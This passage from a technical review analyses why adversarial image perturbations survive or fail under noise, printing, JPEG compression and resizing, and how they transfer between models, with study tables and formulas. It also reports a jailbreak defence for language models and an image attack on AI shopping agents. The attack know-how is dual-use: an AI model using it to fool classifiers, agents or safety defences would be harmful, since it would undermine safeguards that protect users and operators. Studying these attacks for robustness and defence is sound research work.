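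Regularisation here means a penalty on large weights during training. Bell and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of the perturbations. The simplest networks needed perturbations so large that the perturbed input was often more stable than a real digit. They suggest that networks with more parameters have more curved boundaries.

However, the difference between networks may partly reflect where each attack stopped. If the boundary of the most regularised network is roughly flat, a persistence of 12.22 puts its adversarial inputs about 6.4 past the boundary, while the clean images lie about 1.0 from it on the other side. L-BFGS would then have overshot the boundary by several times the distance needed to reach it. Without the margins at which each attack stopped, one can't tell how much of the difference comes from curvature and how much from overshoot.

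### Printing and photographing

Gaussian noise is convenient for theory, but a real image is more likely to pass through a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, researchers printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone, without carefully controlling lighting, angle or distance. They then cropped the photographs automatically and classified them with Inception v3.

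They compared three attacks, each limited to changing a pixel value by at most ε levels: the fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it that take steps of one level. The basic iterative method steps away from the correct class, while the least-likely-class method steps towards the class the model rates least probable for the clean image. Only the least-likely-class method is targeted.

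They measured survival by the destruction rate:

destruction rate = Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x′)) · c(T(x′)) / Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x′))

Here x is a clean image, x′ is its adversarial version, T is the transformation, and c is 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images on which the attack worked, and the numerator counts those the model labels correctly again after the transformation. The measure counts only returns to the correct label, so it can miss many failures of a targeted attack.

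They ran each test on 102 randomly chosen images, then repeated it on 102 images that they selected in advance. For the second group, the model had to label the clean image correctly and give the adversarial image a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.8. The correct label also couldn't be among the adversarial image's top five. These are the destruction rates from photographs, with the random images first and the confident ones second:

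| ε | Fast | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

The targeted attack was the most fragile at every perturbation size. An image that regained its correct label when photographed had lost its target label, so at most 28 per cent of the randomly chosen adversarial images can have kept the target label, even at ε = 16.

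Early stopping can't fully explain why the iterative attacks did so badly. They ran for a fixed number of steps, 20 at ε = 16, and didn't stop when the label changed. The confident images weren't near the label threshold either, since a probability of 0.8 guarantees a logit margin of at least 1.39. The paper suggests that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier for a camera to spoil. The single-step attack also makes a larger perturbation, because it moves every pixel value by the full ε.

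The results for confident images show that a confidence cutoff doesn't ensure survival. At all four sizes, selecting these images lowered the destruction rate for the fast attack but raised it for both iterative attacks. The paper's explanation is that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence by adapting to fine details of the image that don't survive the camera.

The selection of images could also be a factor. An image counts as destroyed only if its correct label returns, and this happens more readily for images that the model recognises easily. After printing, the model correctly labelled the clean versions of 89 to 96 per cent of the images selected for the iterative attacks, but only 77 to 89 per cent of those selected for the fast attack. That difference is much too small to explain the gap between 5.1 and 60.0 per cent at ε = 16, but it could explain some of the smaller changes.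 Some of the rates for random images are also based on fewer than 50 successful attacks.

More importantly, the selection compares different images. It shows that inputs the model happened to classify with high confidence weren't more likely to survive, but leaves open whether raising a particular input's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would help it survive.

To see which parts of the process destroyed the adversarial inputs, the researchers also applied simpler transformations digitally, using 1,000 images and ε = 16. Changes to brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5 per cent of the inputs from the fast and basic iterative attacks and less than 20 per cent of those from the least-likely-class attack. Blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression were much more destructive, eliminating up to 80 or 90 per cent of the inputs from the iterative attacks, but none destroyed every input. The three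 attacks ranked in the same order as in the photographs.

Brightness and contrast changes do little harm to adversarial inputs because a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, leaving the perturbation as it was, and a contrast change scales the perturbation together with the rest of the image. Blur and compression, however, can remove the perturbation while keeping most of the picture.

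### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations often consist of such detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested ImageNet photographs attacked with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed at quality 75. On clean images, the model gave its original label an average probability of about 0.6. An attack that changed each pixel value by one level reduced this to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. With attacks of five or ten levels, compression made almost no difference.

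One of their images shows that an adversarial input can pass a high probability cutoff and still fail after compression. The model originally classified a lizard as "agama" with a probability of 0.99. After a one-level attack, it gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.9. After the attacked image was compressed, it gave "agama" 0.96.

Dziugaite and colleagues then tested whether any change as large as the one made by JPEG compression would have had the same effect. They randomly shuffled JPEG's changes to the pixel values across the image and added them to the adversarial image. The correct label didn't recover, and its average probability fell even lower. The direction of JPEG's change therefore matters as well as its size, much as rounding does the most harm when it exactly reverses a small perturbation. The formula Φ(d/σ) assumes noise with no preferred direction,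 so it can badly overestimate survival under compression.

A larger probability gap might still help. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* shows two adversarial versions of one picture, both classified as "ship" with a probability of 0.6. After compression at quality 60, the version with the larger gap was still classified as "ship", with a probability of 0.5. The other was classified as "dog" with a probability of 0.52, and its "ship" probability fell to 0.36. With ten classes, a probability of 0.6 allows any logit margin from 0.41 to 2.60, so two versions with equal confidence could differ greatly in margin.

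Over the whole CIFAR-10 test, 76 per cent of the inputs from the probability-gap attack kept their target label after compression, compared with 52.3 per cent for iterative gradient sign. The attacks also differ in pixel choice and budget, as described above, so the probability gap may explain only part of the higher rate.

### Adding margin or changing direction

An attacker who expects a particular disturbance can either continue in the same direction until the margin is larger than the amount the disturbance would remove, or look for a perturbation that the disturbance affects less.

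A variation on the linear example shows the difference. Eight of the sixteen weights alternate between +1 and −1, and the other eight are all +1. The gradient still has norm 4 and the clean input still has margin −2. Suppose the system blurs each image by replacing neighbouring pairs of pixels with their average. The clean image has equal values within each pair, so the blur leaves it unchanged. Where the weights alternate, an attack along the gradient raises one pixel of each pair and lowers the other by the same amount, so the blur cancels both changes. Only the other eight pixels contribute, and the margin rises by 2 per unit of distance instead of 4.

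An attack that computes its gradient through the blur ignores the alternating pixels and moves only the other eight. Its margin rises by 2.83 per unit of distance, with or without the blur:

| Attack | Distance moved | Probability before blur | Margin before blur | Margin after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient, first crossing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.04 | −0.98 |
| Along the gradient, more margin | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.92 | −0.04 |
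| Through the blur | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The third input has a probability of only 0.53 and survives, while the second fails despite a probability of 0.87 and a larger perturbation. With more margin, the second input would survive once it had moved more than 1.0. If all sixteen weights alternated, the blur would cancel the whole perturbation, and no margin would be enough.

The general version of the third attack is called expectation over transformations. The attacker chooses a set of transformations T that the input might undergo and minimises the average loss over them:

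E_T [ −log p_t(T(x + δ)) ]

At each step, the attack draws several random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves the input along the average gradient. With Gaussian noise and a linear margin, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy, so averaging gives the same direction as an ordinary attack, and only extra margin makes the input more robust. The method can find a better direction when the boundary is curved or when the disturbance tends to shift the input in a particular direction, as blur and compression do.

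Arnab and colleagues tested how much averaging the gradient over random transformations helps an attack withstand random JPEG compression, blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. Their attack on a segmentation network ran for a set number of steps and aimed at the least likely class for each pixel. All four transformations substantially weakened the ordinary attack, especially compression and blur, although they lowered the network's score on clean images by about 2 per cent at most. With averaging over ten random transformations per step, compression and blur gave only slight protection, and the other two gave none.

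JPEG compression involves rounding, so it has no useful gradient. Arnab and colleagues computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged, and this approximation was good enough.

Their results for resizing are the clearest. The network they used can process an image at 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its size. The table gives its score on attacked images as a percentage of its score on clean ones, for a budget of eight levels, so a low number means a successful attack:

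| Attack made for | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| 75% | 92.0 | 17.9 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 96.9 | 89.9 | 15.5 |
| All three sizes | 20.0 | 20.4 | 16.8 |

An attack made at full size lost nearly all its effect when the network received the image at half size. An attack that included all three sizes had almost the full effect at each one, within the same limit of eight levels.

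The method's weakness is that the attacker has to guess which transformations the system will apply, as Budhkar and colleagues did when they simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. Arnab and colleagues found that perturbations optimised for JPEG or blur worked poorly when the system changed the colours or converted the image to greyscale. Perturbations optimised for greyscale carried over best to the other transformations, and Arnab and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

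Adding random noise during the attack may be a reasonable choice for an attacker who doesn't know how the input will later be altered. The attack in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. Its inputs had lower destruction rates than ordinary ones under noise, and also under rotation, blur and JPEG compression, which the attack had never simulated. However, the researchers made the inputs on one network and tested them on another, so the experiment can't separate robustness to these changes from better transfer between models.

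Randomly changing characters in a text prompt is comparable to rounding the pixel values of an image. Robey and colleagues (2023) based SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, on the finding that prompts optimised to get past a model's safety training often stop working after small random changes to their characters. The defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and goes by the majority result. However, the transformations in Arnab and colleagues' experiments looked like a strong defence until the attack took them into account, so success against prompts made without the defence in mind is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it.

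## Does a larger margin help an attack work on other models?

Attackers often can't compute gradients on the model they want to fool, called the victim. They can instead attack a model of their own, the surrogate, and submit the result to the victim. The attack transfers if the victim also gives the target label. The victim's decision boundary differs from the surrogate's, so near-threshold inputs ought to be fragile here too. A small shift in the boundary can undo the attack, just as a small change to the input from noise or compression can.

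Carlini and Wagner tested this on handwritten digits by raising κ, the logit margin their attack aims for, from 0 to 40. They trained two networks of the same design, each on half of the training images, then attacked the first and tested the adversarial images on the second. The share that also fooled the second network rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent. When they trained the second network by defensive distillation, the share reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40.

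The distilled network may have needed twice the margin because its boundary is a little further away. Direct attacks on it needed perturbations about a quarter longer. Its very large logits can't be the reason, because κ refers to the surrogate's logits and the scale of the victim's logits doesn't affect its labels.

Raising κ clearly works between similar digit networks, but it changes two things at once, because a higher margin also takes a longer perturbation.

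### How far the two models have to agree

The linear example shows how margin and transfer are connected. The clean input is 0.5 from the surrogate's boundary, and the surrogate's margin rises by 4 per unit of distance. Suppose the victim is also linear and its boundary is also 0.5 away, but its gradient points at an angle θ to the surrogate's. Moving a distance s along the surrogate's gradient brings the input only s·cos θ closer to the victim's boundary. To transfer, the attack therefore needs

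s > 0.5 / cos θ, which gives a surrogate margin above 2(1/cos θ − 1)

| cos θ | Distance needed | Surrogate margin needed | Target probability on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 18 | over 0.9999999 |
| 0 or less | no distance is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

An attack that stops as soon as the input crosses the surrogate's decision boundary transfers only to a nearly identical model, such as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the surrogate. With a confidence cutoff of 0.9, the input ends up at a distance of 1.05 from the clean image, which is enough if cos θ is above 0.48, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Below that, the attacker needs either a larger margin or a direction better aligned with the victim's gradient, and no margin is enough if the gradients are at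 right angles.

### Changing only the stopping condition

Li, Tondi and colleagues tested the effect of margin on image-forensics networks, which detect edited pictures. Earlier studies had found that attacks on such detectors rarely transfer. Li and colleagues suspected this was because the attack software stops close to the boundary. They left the attacks otherwise unchanged but applied the stopping rule described earlier, with a required logit margin c.

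Li and colleagues trained detectors for median filtering (a type of smoothing), shrinking the image to 80 per cent, and adding faint noise. The detectors' architectures were BSnet (three convolutional layers), BC+net (nine), and VGG-16 (thirteen). The training images came from two photo collections, one from cameras and one from phones and tablets. For each test, they attacked 500 edited images to make the detector classify them as unedited. The attacks were Carlini and Wagner's, PGD, iterative gradient sign, and iterative gradient sign with momentum.

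They measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change per pixel, in levels, so a 20-decibel fall in PSNR means r is ten times as large. The table gives their results for median filtering, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and BSnet as the victim. The values of r are approximate, calculated from the average PSNR.

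| Required margin c | Carlini and Wagner: transfer | PSNR | r | Iterative gradient sign: transfer | PSNR | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 0.09 | 27.2% | 58.1 dB | 0.32 |
| 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 dB | 0.47 | 71.0% | 47.9 dB | 1.03 |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 51.5 dB | 0.68 | 88.2% | 45.3 dB | 1.39 |
| 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 dB | 1.00 | 96.4% | 42.5 dB | 1.91 |

Transfer rose from 8.4 to 91.2 per cent as the perturbation grew elevenfold, though the perturbation still averaged only about one pixel level. Between c = 12 and c = 13, the margin increased by only a twelfth, while the perturbation doubled and transfer rose by 41 percentage points. Iterative gradient sign also needed more steps as c increased. With c = 0, it typically stopped after one or two.

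Comparing different attacks helps to separate margin from perturbation size. At a PSNR of about 48 decibels, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a margin of 13 and transferred 91.2 per cent of the time. Iterative gradient sign changed the input by nearly the same amount, but had a margin of 12 and transferred 71.0 per cent of the time. With BSnet as the surrogate and BC+net as the victim, margin predicted transfer almost regardless of perturbation size. At c = 100, the four attacks transferred between 83.6 and 86.2 per cent of the time, although their PSNR ranged from 42.7 to 45.2 decibels.

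These comparisons suggest that a larger margin helps, but they don't isolate its effect, because different attacks also change the image in different directions. Nor do the comparisons all agree. Li and colleagues attacked a BSnet detector of resizing and tested the resulting images on a BSnet trained on the other photo collection. At a margin of 50, the transfer rate was 39.2 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 67.2 per cent for iterative gradient sign, which made larger changes.

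### Where more margin didn't help

With BC+net as the surrogate and BSnet as the victim, attacks on the resizing detector never transferred more than about 20 per cent of the time at an acceptable image quality. Li and colleagues attribute this to a nearly vanishing gradient on the surrogate. Nearly perpendicular gradients on the two models would also produce low transfer rates, so the cause can't be determined from the rates alone.

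In another resizing test, the surrogate and victim differed in both architecture and training images. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred 17.0 per cent of the time with a margin of 400, compared with 91.2 per cent for a margin of 13 in the table above. These margins aren't comparable because the surrogates' logits differ in scale.

In one case, transfer fell as the margin grew. For resizing, with BSnet as the surrogate and BC+net as the victim, transfer by Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 85.2 per cent at c = 80 to 80.4 per cent at c = 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the victim's boundary a second time and regained their correct label. This can happen if the boundary curves, and they show one image for which this happened. But the drop is only about twice its standard error for 500 images, treating the two groups as independent, and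 transfer by the iterative gradient sign attack improved slightly over the same range.

All these detectors have only two classes, so any image that changes class ends up in the attacker's target class. With a thousand classes, the victim model can misclassify an image without assigning it to the target class.

### Were targeted attacks stopping too early?

Researchers long considered targeted transfer between ImageNet classifiers extremely difficult. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, traced much of the difficulty to a stopping rule. Most earlier studies had ended their attacks after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks keep improving for much longer.

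Zhao and colleagues used iterative gradient sign with a limit of 16 levels per pixel value and steps of two levels. They added three existing techniques: momentum, smoothing of the gradient, and random resizing and padding of the image before each step. Random resizing made the greatest difference, and either of the others alone hardly helped. They attacked 1,000 images, each with a target class assigned in advance, using either cross-entropy or the logit loss, −Z_t. These are the percentages that transferred from a ResNet-50 surrogate:

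| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

After 20 steps on DenseNet-121, the two losses look almost equally good. After 300, they are 30 percentage points apart.

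The limit of 16 levels is the same throughout, so a larger budget can't explain the improvement. With steps of two levels, a pixel value can reach that limit in eight steps. The average change per pixel may still have grown after step 20, but much of the effect of the later steps must be to rearrange the perturbation.

Extra steps didn't always help. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy attacks never transferred more than 0.7 per cent of the time to any of the three victims, however long they ran. *LGV* (2022) builds its surrogate from many sets of weights collected during extra training. In its tests, attacks on an ordinary network transferred best after about 50 steps, but by then attacks on the LGV surrogate were already getting worse against two Inception networks.

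### Why the logit loss keeps improving

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit loss by the fading softmax gradient described earlier, which affects only cross-entropy.

However, this explanation seems incomplete, because fading has little effect on attacks that use only the sign of the gradient. Momentum doesn't change this, since these attacks rescale each gradient to a fixed size before adding it. The two losses must therefore differ in direction. Under cross-entropy, the attack moves along

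∇Z_t − Σ_{i≠t} q_i ∇Z_i, where q_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(Z_j)

The weights q_i add up to 1, and nearly all of that weight goes to the non-target classes with the highest logits. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the input away from the few classes that currently have the highest logits. The logit loss depends only on the target logit, so it moves the input along ∇Z_t.

Weng and colleagues varied these weights by changing the temperature T in the attack's loss, although they describe this as a way to keep the margin growing. A higher T spreads the weights q_i more evenly over the rivals. They used the same budget and step size as Zhao and colleagues. These are the transfer rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, in per cent:

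| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 34.2 | 62.8 | 67.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 30.4 | 65.6 | 74.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 30.0 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| Logit loss | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |

At T = 100, the rival classes have almost equal weights and their average effect is close to zero, so the attack behaves like the logit loss. The transfer rates of the two agree to within about a percentage point. The best result, at T = 5, comes from giving the leading rivals some extra weight but not too much. The margin levels off at T = 1 but keeps growing at T = 5 and T = 20, so margin and transfer improve together. However, the temperature can only have affected the margin by changing the direction of the steps.

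Weng and colleagues also tried two other losses. One divides the logits at each step by the current gap between the highest two. The other minimises the angle between the image's last-layer features and the target class's weight vector, regardless of the size of the logits. After 300 steps, the first loss reached 76.5 per cent and the second 77.2 per cent on the same pair of models. Combining the angle loss with T = 5 reached 82.4 per cent, the highest rate for this pair.

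Neither the angle loss nor the gap-based loss is reliable in every setting. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the angle loss transferred 0.5 per cent of the time, against 11.6 per cent for the logit loss. The gap-based loss reached 87.4 per cent with targets that the model already ranked second for the clean image, but only 23.0 per cent with the lowest-ranked targets. On those targets, the logit loss reached 52.4 per cent and the angle loss 66.3 per cent.

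### Is it the margin or the features?

Transfer depends on more than the size of the margin. To test whether directly maximising the margin gives the best transfer, Zhao and colleagues put the margin term from Carlini and Wagner's attack into their own. Raising κ generally improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. The plain logit loss did much better at every κ they tried. They suggest that pushing down the other classes interferes with maximising the target logit.

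This counts against the view that larger margins make attacks transfer better, but it doesn't refute it. The margin loss also converged slowly, and the comparison doesn't include the final margins, so the logit loss might have produced larger margins.

The main alternative explanation is that an attack transfers when it adds features that many networks associate with the target class. A large margin on the surrogate would then be a sign that the attack had added enough of these features, and an attack that got its margin from quirks of the surrogate wouldn't transfer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, their attacks produced recognisable patterns of the target class. In another test, they optimised a perturbation on a plain grey image and added it to 1,000 photographs. VGG-16 gave the target label to 65.9 per cent of the photographs when the perturbation was optimised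 with the logit loss, and to 20.1 per cent with cross-entropy. VGG-16 was also the model they had attacked, so this test measures how well the perturbation generalises across images, not across models.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, linked how well a perturbation works on other images to how well it transfers to other models. They made perturbations for individual images on DenseNet-121, then added each one to all the other images and counted how many got the target label. They did this for plain iterative gradient sign and for a version with momentum, smoothing and random resizing. For every image, the second version's perturbation worked on more of the other images, and that version also transfers better between models. Two attacks are thin evidence for a general rule, so the attack they built on the idea is a better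 test. At each step, it applies the same perturbation to the whole image and to an enlarged random crop, and rewards similar internal features in both. It transferred better than the existing methods they compared it with.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for the features explanation in *Everywhere Attack*. They noticed that a surrogate and a victim often use different parts of the picture to recognise the target class, so an attack that builds one convincing target object in one place fails if the victim uses another part. Their method divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step it picks nine at random, fills the area around each with a neutral colour, and attacks these nine pictures together with the whole image. The final image has features of the target class all over it.

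They kept the budget at 16 levels and ran every attack for 200 steps. The table gives average transfer rates over four victims, in per cent, with and without the method:

| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, everywhere | Logit loss | Logit loss, everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 49.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 38.5 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
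| Inception v3 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 8.4 |

For three of the four surrogates, cross-entropy with the new method did better than the ordinary logit loss. The location of the target features can therefore matter more than the choice of loss, at the same budget and step count. However, the new method uses more computation, because each step processes ten images instead of one. Zeng and colleagues also don't report margins, and attacking the blocks might have raised the margin on the whole image as well. A direct test would compare inputs with the same surrogate margin and perturbation size but different perturbation patterns, and none of these studies ran one.

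Changing the surrogate also helps. With the logit loss, attacks made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred to the same four victim models 46.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38.6 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Zeng and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks learn features closer to what people see, which also fits the features explanation.

### A bigger change or more surrogates

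Most of these experiments fix the budget at 16 levels, which makes it easy to forget how much depends on it. Zhao and colleagues also ran the logit loss with 8 levels, using ten target classes and either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths as surrogates. These are the transfer rates to DenseNet-121:

| Surrogates | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5% | 75.9% |
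| Four ResNets | 92.6% | 99.4% |

Halving the budget lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points with one surrogate but by only 7 with four. Four surrogates with a budget of 8 levels also did better than one with a budget of 16.

The linear example suggests why. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the victim, have a cosine of ρ. If the attacker averages the gradients of N surrogates, scaled to equal length, the cosine between that average and the victim's gradient is

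ρ√N / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the cosine is 0.2 for one surrogate and 0.32 for four, so the distance needed falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. It falls because the parts of the gradients specific to each surrogate partly cancel, while the shared part remains. Each extra surrogate helps less than the one before, since the cosine cannot exceed √ρ, or 0.45 here.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack on AI agents that must stay within a price limit. The attack alters the images the agents see. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time with one surrogate, 16 per cent with another, and 41 per cent with both. Adding two more surrogates raised the success rate to only 45 per cent. These figures are rounded and presented as descriptive, so small differences between them mean little.

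### Transfer to less similar victims

The high rates above come mostly from pairs of networks trained on the same ImageNet classes. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), the best attacks made the surrogate, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), output the target label 85.5 per cent of the time. The same attacks succeeded at most 1.4 per cent of the time on any of five other standard classifiers.

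The type of image encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into features, also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on a CLIP encoder, which is trained to match images with captions, 52 per cent on a relative of CLIP, and 45 and 39 per cent on two encoders outside the CLIP family. The paper takes this preliminary result as a sign that the attack partly exploits quirks of CLIP.

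Several groups have also tested transfer on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. They counted an attack as successful if the target appeared anywhere on the list. Zhao and colleagues used four surrogates and succeeded on 7 of 100 images with cross-entropy and 18 with the logit loss. Weng and colleagues got 16 with the logit loss and 15 with T = 5, so the temperature's advantage in transfer between ImageNet networks didn't appear on the service.

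Zeng and colleagues used a single adversarially trained surrogate and succeeded on 6 images with the logit loss and 11 after adding their method. They then tried an attack that mixes features of other clean images into the surrogate's internal layers, so the target's features have to outweigh them. It succeeded on 26 images alone and 47 with their method. The service may have changed between these studies, so only comparisons within each study are reliable. In this study, the most successful attacks were designed to keep the target's features strong when mixed with those of other images and in every part of the image.

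Transfer can also depend on which label the attacker wants. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) tested attacks on a victim network that distinguishes real photographs from AI-generated ones. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 and a surrogate built on CLIP features. They made 45 of 117 generated images pass as real but none of 122 real photographs pass as generated. One possible reason is that the real photographs were further from the victim's boundary. An attacker who sees only the surrogate's margin cannot check this.

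## How far past the boundary must an input lie to survive changes to the model?

Sometimes the victim is an altered copy of the model that the attacker optimised against, because its owner has trained it further or compressed it. The copy starts with the same decision boundary as the original, so the input's success depends on how far the alteration moves that boundary. The best measurements come from model fingerprinting, which uses adversarial inputs meant to work on altered copies of one model and fail on every other model.

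### Proving ownership with adversarial inputs

Suppose a thief copies a company's classifier and offers the copy as a rival service. The thief may have altered the copy by fine-tuning (training it further), pruning (deleting weights or whole filters to make it smaller) or distillation (training a new network to reproduce the stolen one's outputs). To test whether the service uses a copy, the company prepares adversarial inputs, records the labels its own model gives them, and submits the same inputs to the service. The matching rate is the share of labels that agree, and a high rate suggests a copy.

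The inputs must keep their labels on altered copies of the model but not on independently trained models. Researchers call these properties robustness and uniqueness. They conflict because moving an input deeper into the target region helps it survive alterations but also makes it more likely to transfer to unrelated models.

### IPGuard

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, control the depth with one parameter, k. Their search starts from an image with label i, aims for a target class j, and minimises

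ReLU(Z_i(x) − Z_j(x) + k) + ReLU(max over t≠i,j of Z_t(x) − Z_i(x))

where ReLU(s) is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The left term reaches zero when the target's logit exceeds the original class's by k. The right term is zero when no third class has a higher logit than the original class. When both are zero, the original class is the target's strongest rival and the logit margin is at least k. The search stops there, or after 1,000 iterations.

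So k is a confidence cutoff, like κ in the Carlini and Wagner attack, but IPGuard doesn't minimize the size of the perturbation. This makes it much faster. It took 38 seconds to produce 100 inputs for a CIFAR-10 network, while the Carlini and Wagner attack took more than five hours. On CIFAR-100, IPGuard's perturbations were about twice as large as the Carlini and Wagner attack's.

Cao and colleagues tested the inputs on fine-tuned, partly retrained and pruned copies, and on independent models that included networks of the same architecture trained from other random starting weights. They combined robustness and uniqueness in one score. For a matching-rate threshold v, let R(v) be the share of copies that reach it and U(v) the share of independent models that don't. The score is

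∫₀¹ min(R(v), U(v)) dv

A score of 1 means every threshold separates the copies from the independent models. As k grew, the score rose and then fell, because matching rates at first increased faster on the copies and later on the independent models. On ImageNet, the score hadn't started to fall by k = 200. With the best k for each dataset, IPGuard scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and the Carlini and Wagner attack with a tuned κ did about equally well.

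The table gives some of the matching rates, in per cent, with each method at its best setting:

| Suspect model | Fast gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned copy | 92 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, copy without 2/16 of its filters | 80 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, copy without 7/16 of its filters | 77 | 9 | 70 | 71 |
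| CIFAR-10, independent, same architecture | 6 to 66 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 9 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned copy | 13 | 39 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, copy without 3/16 of its filters | 0 | 1 | 99 | 90 |

Iterative gradient sign stops at the first success, and the adversarial inputs it produced were fragile. Removing 2/16 of the filters and retraining left the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 91 per cent, but 59 per cent of these inputs no longer received their adversarial labels. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor guide to whether near-threshold inputs still work.

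The attacks also move images in different directions, so margin may not explain the whole difference between the columns. The experiments that varied only k are better evidence that a larger margin helps. The fast gradient sign results are harder to interpret because a single step towards an unlikely class often fails to reach it, and the fingerprint then records whatever label the owner's model gives. If that is still the original label, independent models will tend to give the same label.

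### High confidence doesn't guarantee survival

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, started from random images instead of photographs and ran PGD for 500 steps towards random target classes. They aimed for a loss below one millionth, which with cross-entropy means a target probability above 0.999999 and a margin of at least 13.8. When they tested the inputs on pruned copies of the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, only 60 per cent kept their labels after 40 per cent of the weights were removed, and 25 per cent did after 80 per cent were removed. Pruning reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

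Wang and colleagues improved survival by adding random noise to the network's weights whenever they computed a gradient. This is the same idea as averaging over image transformations, applied to the model. They also tried removing coarse patterns from the image after each step, because different networks tend to rely on the same coarse patterns. The table gives the percentage of 100 inputs that got the target label:

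| Largest weight noise | Coarse patterns removed | 40% pruned copies | 80% pruned copies | Independent VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 60 | 25 | 47 |
| 0.001 | No | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.007 | No | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| 0 | Yes | 69 | 29 | 16 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 89 | 56 | 24 |
| 0.007 | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98 |

More weight noise helped the inputs survive pruning but also made them transfer to VGG-19, an unrelated network. With noise of 0.001, removing coarse patterns cut this transfer from 60 to 24 per cent and barely affected survival. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters here too, although VGG-19 was the only independent model in this experiment.

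### Calculating the distance

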